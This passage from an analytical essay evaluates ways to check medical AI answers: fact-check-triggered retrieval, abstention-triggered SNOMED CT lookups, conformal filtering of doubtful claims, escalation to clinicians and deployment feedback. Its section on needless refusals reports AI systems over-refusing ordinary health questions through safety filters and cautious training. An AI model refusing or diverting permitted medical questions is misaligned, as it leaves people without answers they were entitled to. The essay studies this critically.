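In the second arm of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues took the questions with the worst-scoring answers under each trigger and gave GPT-4o relevant facts retrieved from the medical knowledge graph. Accuracy rose, and the FAITH scores of the justifications rose even more clearly. The higher FAITH scores are weak evidence of improvement, because a justification that repeats facts from the graph will tend to score well when FAITH checks it against the same graph.

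It makes sense to retrieve facts only for answers that score too low, because retrieval can make good answers worse. Tran and colleagues saw this happen with Llama 3 70B on three of their five question sets. Their method, Fact-Check-then-RAG, keeps any answer that passes their checker, RAFE. If an answer fails, the model answers again with the documents that RAFE found while checking it. Zhou and colleagues recommend the FAITH trigger for a weaker reason, that it takes less computation than retrieving facts for every question. That seems doubtful, because FAITH itself needs several model calls and a graph search for every answer.

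| Question set | No retrieval | Retrieval for every question | Fact-Check-then-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 73.5% | 68.6% | 77.5% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| MedMCQA | 71.2% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| PubMedQA | 60.6% | 70.8% | 73.6% |
| BioASQ | 80.6% | 87.7% | 87.9% |

The trigger may not explain all of the improvement. Ordinary retrieval searched with the exam question, while RAFE searched separately for evidence on each statement in the answer, which probably found better documents. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant in conventional medical RAG, and that nearly a third of searches found no relevant passage. Conventional RAG made the models' answers less factual and less complete than they were without retrieval. Better retrieval helped, but its benefit over no retrieval was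 generally smaller for models that did better on their own.

Answering again also lets through errors that withholding would have stopped. RAFE's results on MedQA imply that it rejected about 36 of every 100 answers, 18 of which were right. After retrieval, about 22 of those 36 were right, assuming the accuracy figures describe the same answers. The other 14 were wrong and reached the user. Withholding all 36 would therefore be better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right one.

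The system should check the new answer too and withhold it if it also fails. Tran and colleagues describe a loop that continues until an answer passes, although they ran only one round. An unlimited loop would be risky because RAFE passed about a third of the wrong answers on MedQA. If a model kept producing new wrong answers to a question and each had the same chance of passing, the system would release an error within three attempts about 70% of the time. It should therefore decline after a set number of failed attempts.

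### Looking up only what the model doesn't know

*Rethinking LLM Verification* uses the model's own abstention as the trigger for a lookup. The model writes out its reasoning about a multiple-choice question, then labels each option true, false or unknown. If it labels any option unknown, the system looks up definitions and synonyms for that option in SNOMED CT, and the model labels all the options again.

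This method raised question-level accuracy from 82.9% to 92.5%. For GPT-5.5 on MedReason, it raised the share of individual answer options judged correctly from 92.0% to 96.2%, and the question-level figures are probably for the same model and dataset. The option-level share rose less for GPT-5.5 on MedQA (97.4% to 98.4%) and for DeepSeek-R1 on both datasets (91.1% to 93.4% on MedReason and 94.2% to 96.0% on MedQA).

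To test whether the lookup caused the gain, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the options for 100 MedReason questions again without the lookup. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.0%, or one option in 400, so they conclude that the SNOMED CT content caused the gain.

That is hard to accept given the reported counts. DeepSeek-R1 labelled only 14 options unknown in the 1,000 MedReason questions, so at most 14 questions, with 56 options in total, should have reached the second stage. Yet the model judged about 90 more options correctly after that stage. The second stage must therefore have changed verdicts on questions where the model had not abstained and the system had looked nothing up.

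In the printed prompts, the first stage has the model judge one option at a time. The second-stage prompt has it compare all the options and states that exactly one is correct, which should help on any multiple-choice exam. (The main text instead describes separate judgments in both stages.) The test without the lookup doesn't rule out a benefit from this change, because GPT-5.5 would have labelled only about ten options unknown in 100 questions, leaving few to judge again.

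Useless lookups also did no visible harm. In one case, SNOMED CT returned a dental term for a question about X-ray positions, and GPT-5.5 still judged the option correctly. GPT-5.5 resolved five of the six options whose lookup failed or was irrelevant, compared with 59 of the 89 that got a plausible definition. The rise to 92.5% is therefore weak evidence that outside knowledge helps a recent model when it is unsure. Much of the rise may come from comparing the options, which isn't possible with patients' questions because they don't come with options.

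### Removing the doubtful claims

When a long answer contains one bad claim, the system can delete that claim and release the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to set the deletion threshold so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability.

GPT-4 splits an answer into claims and rates its certainty about each one, and the system deletes the claims below a threshold. Setting the threshold requires $n$ calibration answers with every claim marked true or false. For answer $i$, let $V_i$ be the highest certainty of any false claim. The threshold must be above $V_i$ to remove everything false from that answer. The developer sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

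$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance that a released answer still contains a false claim. The system keeps only the claims that score above this value.

With 99 calibration answers and $\alpha=10\%$, $k$ is 90. If a new answer resembles the calibration answers, its $V$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the system deletes every false claim. Like the earlier guarantees, this one holds only on average over all questions.

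Mohri and Hashimoto report that the share of fully correct answers could rise from 30% to 80% on biographies and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, with most of the claims kept. However, an answer with no claims left counts as correct because nothing in it is false, so blank answers can produce a high score.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measures how often that happens when a model can search Wikipedia several times before answering general-knowledge questions. The table shows GPT-6 Luna's results with a 95% target.

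| Question set | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, but 83% were blank. Only about 15% of the questions got a fully supported answer that wasn't blank, compared with 65% before filtering. Llama 3.1 8B lost a similar amount, keeping 12% to 39% of its claims.

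Part of the loss comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 answers and a 95% target, $k$ is 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, and a single unsupported claim with a high score can eliminate most later answers. The score was also crude because it measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages and how similar those passages were to the search query, and a false claim can closely resemble a relevant passage.

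John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed this loss in 2024 and tested their methods on biographies and medical answers. They accept a weaker guarantee for questions where a strict one would delete too much, and they train the scoring function so that the filter keeps more claims. A user could then see a fuller answer with a stated probability of, say, 75% instead of a nearly empty one with 95%, though this helps only if the user understands what the probability means.

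A developer can also tolerate a small share of false claims instead of aiming for none. A limit on that share is harder to guarantee, because stricter filtering can raise it. If an answer has four true claims and one false one, 20% are false, but if the filter deletes two of the true claims, a third are false. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by starting from a strict threshold and loosening it only as long as the estimated risk stays within the limit. On medical questions, the paper reports that this method controlled the false share more tightly than existing methods and kept more of the true claims.

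None of these guarantees covers what is missing from the edited answer. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic and adds, with less certainty, that it interacts with the patient's blood thinner. If the filter deletes the warning, every remaining claim may be true, but the advice is more dangerous. The filter probably shouldn't delete doubtful warnings the way it deletes doubtful recommendations. The system could keep the warning and mark it as unconfirmed, or withhold the recommendation too.

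### Asking the user for missing facts

Retrieval can't help if the missing fact is about the patient. Suppose a woman asks which antibiotic suits her urinary infection. In ten attempts, a model recommends trimethoprim six times and another drug four times, and the reason it gives for the other drug is that she might be pregnant. Semantic entropy would flag the answer, and the justifications would show that the system should ask whether she is pregnant. If the answers instead differed over which drug works best, the system should search the medical literature. A FAITH score wouldn't distinguish these cases, since both recommendations could be well supported in the graph.

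The MedAbstain tests showed that a developer can't rely on the model to detect the gap unprompted. Prompting it to ask more questions can make the exchange long. In the KnowGuard experiments, the most accurate of the methods that relied on GPT-4's own judgment took an average of 13 rounds on the MedQA cases, which is a lot for someone who feels ill. The simulated patients in those experiments revealed the relevant facts when asked, but real patients may not know their kidney function or the name of their blood pressure tablet. A system therefore needs a way to stop asking and refer them to somebody who can find out.

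### Passing the question to a clinician

Passing the question to a clinician is the natural choice when the stakes are high, but the cases add up quickly. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant built into the health records of an academic medical centre. It handled 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, about 335 a day. If a patient service of that size flagged 10% of its answers, clinicians would receive about 34 questions a day. At five minutes each, that is nearly three hours of work a day, and about half of the flagged answers might have been right anyway.

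Reviewers may also be poor at catching the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of how physicians respond to wrong suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. The errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

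A developer setting a threshold needs to compare wrong advice with no advice, but the trial compared it with right advice. The 14-point difference therefore includes both the harm from the errors and any benefit from the error-free suggestions. Separating them would require a third group with no AI. *Rethinking LLM Verification* cites an earlier randomized trial in which access to a language model didn't improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. If good advice helped as little here, most of the 14 points would be harm, which would favour a strict threshold. But the two trials used different cases and physicians, so this is only a rough inference.

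Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

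These results are a reason not to show a reviewer the low-scoring answer straight away. The reviewer could first see the question and the retrieved evidence, form a view, and then compare it with the model's answer. This would take longer, and neither study tested it. A trigger that removes most of the errors could also make the remaining errors in released answers harder to spot, because users may come to trust the system as the radiologists did after ten correct suggestions.

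### The cost of needless refusals

Withholding an answer is harmless only if the person can get a good one elsewhere. A patient may call a doctor, search the web or give up, and there is little evidence on which of these happens. The exam results show how many right answers a trigger withholds, but most of the needless non-answers researchers have counted on health questions so far came from safety filters and cautious training rather than from score triggers.

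Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) report one such count in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*. They entered 500 common health questions into Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, during the four days of its first release. A filter for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry diverted 48.6% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported a rate below 5% of sessions, but that figure covered every kind of use. Another 21 answers stopped partway through, which may be worse for a patient than no answer, because the missing part could contain a warning.

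The filter diverted 32 of 36 questions about cancer but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It diverted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest that medical vocabulary overlaps with the vocabulary the filter screens for, though their study can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject. They didn't record whether Opus 4.8 then answered the diverted questions, so 48.6% is not a refusal rate. Anthropic also changed the filter when it restored access in July.

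Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 95 of the same questions (19%) outright. Fable 5's filter diverted only 25 of those 95. If the questions themselves had been dangerous, the two systems should have agreed more often.

Cautious training can have an even larger effect. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from a Swedish exam for doctors. The model referred the user to a medical professional 74% of the time. It got 6.4% of all the questions right, or about a quarter of those it didn't decline. That is not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the refusals did little to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Some of the errors may be due to strict marking, which counted any answer in the wrong format as wrong.

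A score-based trigger should be more selective, but it too could withhold more answers on some subjects than on others, as FAITH might on rare diseases. Counting the withheld answers by subject and having a clinician mark a sample of them would show whether it does.

### Evidence from systems in use

There is still little evidence from systems in routine use. Tran and colleagues adapted a model to 208 internal documents in a healthcare organisation and raised its factuality score from 0.438 to 0.803. But they retrained the model partly on RAFE's rankings of its answers. If the factuality score also came from RAFE, the model was trained on the same measure used to test it, and we can't infer much from the increase about how many patients or doctors got better answers.

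Unell and colleagues' evidence is closer to practice, since it comes from clinicians who used the assistant and could mark a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a thumbs down before the assistant answered. This trigger uses the wording of the query, the user's profession and department, and which language model will respond, so it is neither a factuality score nor an uncertainty score. Over 19 weeks, it had an AUROC of 0.719.

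With a strict threshold, the classifier would have withheld 25 of 427 responses, 22 of which clinicians had rejected. This would have left 146 rejected responses in place and raised the acceptance rate only from 61% to 64%. With a loose threshold, it would have flagged 167 of the 168 rejected responses, but also 248 of the 259 accepted ones. Unell and colleagues suggest the loose threshold for milder measures, such as a warning or an extra check, though a warning on 97% of responses would soon lose its effect. They calculated these figures from past feedback and didn't withhold any responses from users.

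A thumbs down is also an imperfect measure of error. Only 1.6% of interactions received feedback, and users applied different standards. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten responses, citing inaccuracies and missing details, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. The nurse practitioners may have needed only a summary, or they may have missed errors that the physicians caught. A hospital would need to know which explanation is right before using such feedback to set a threshold.
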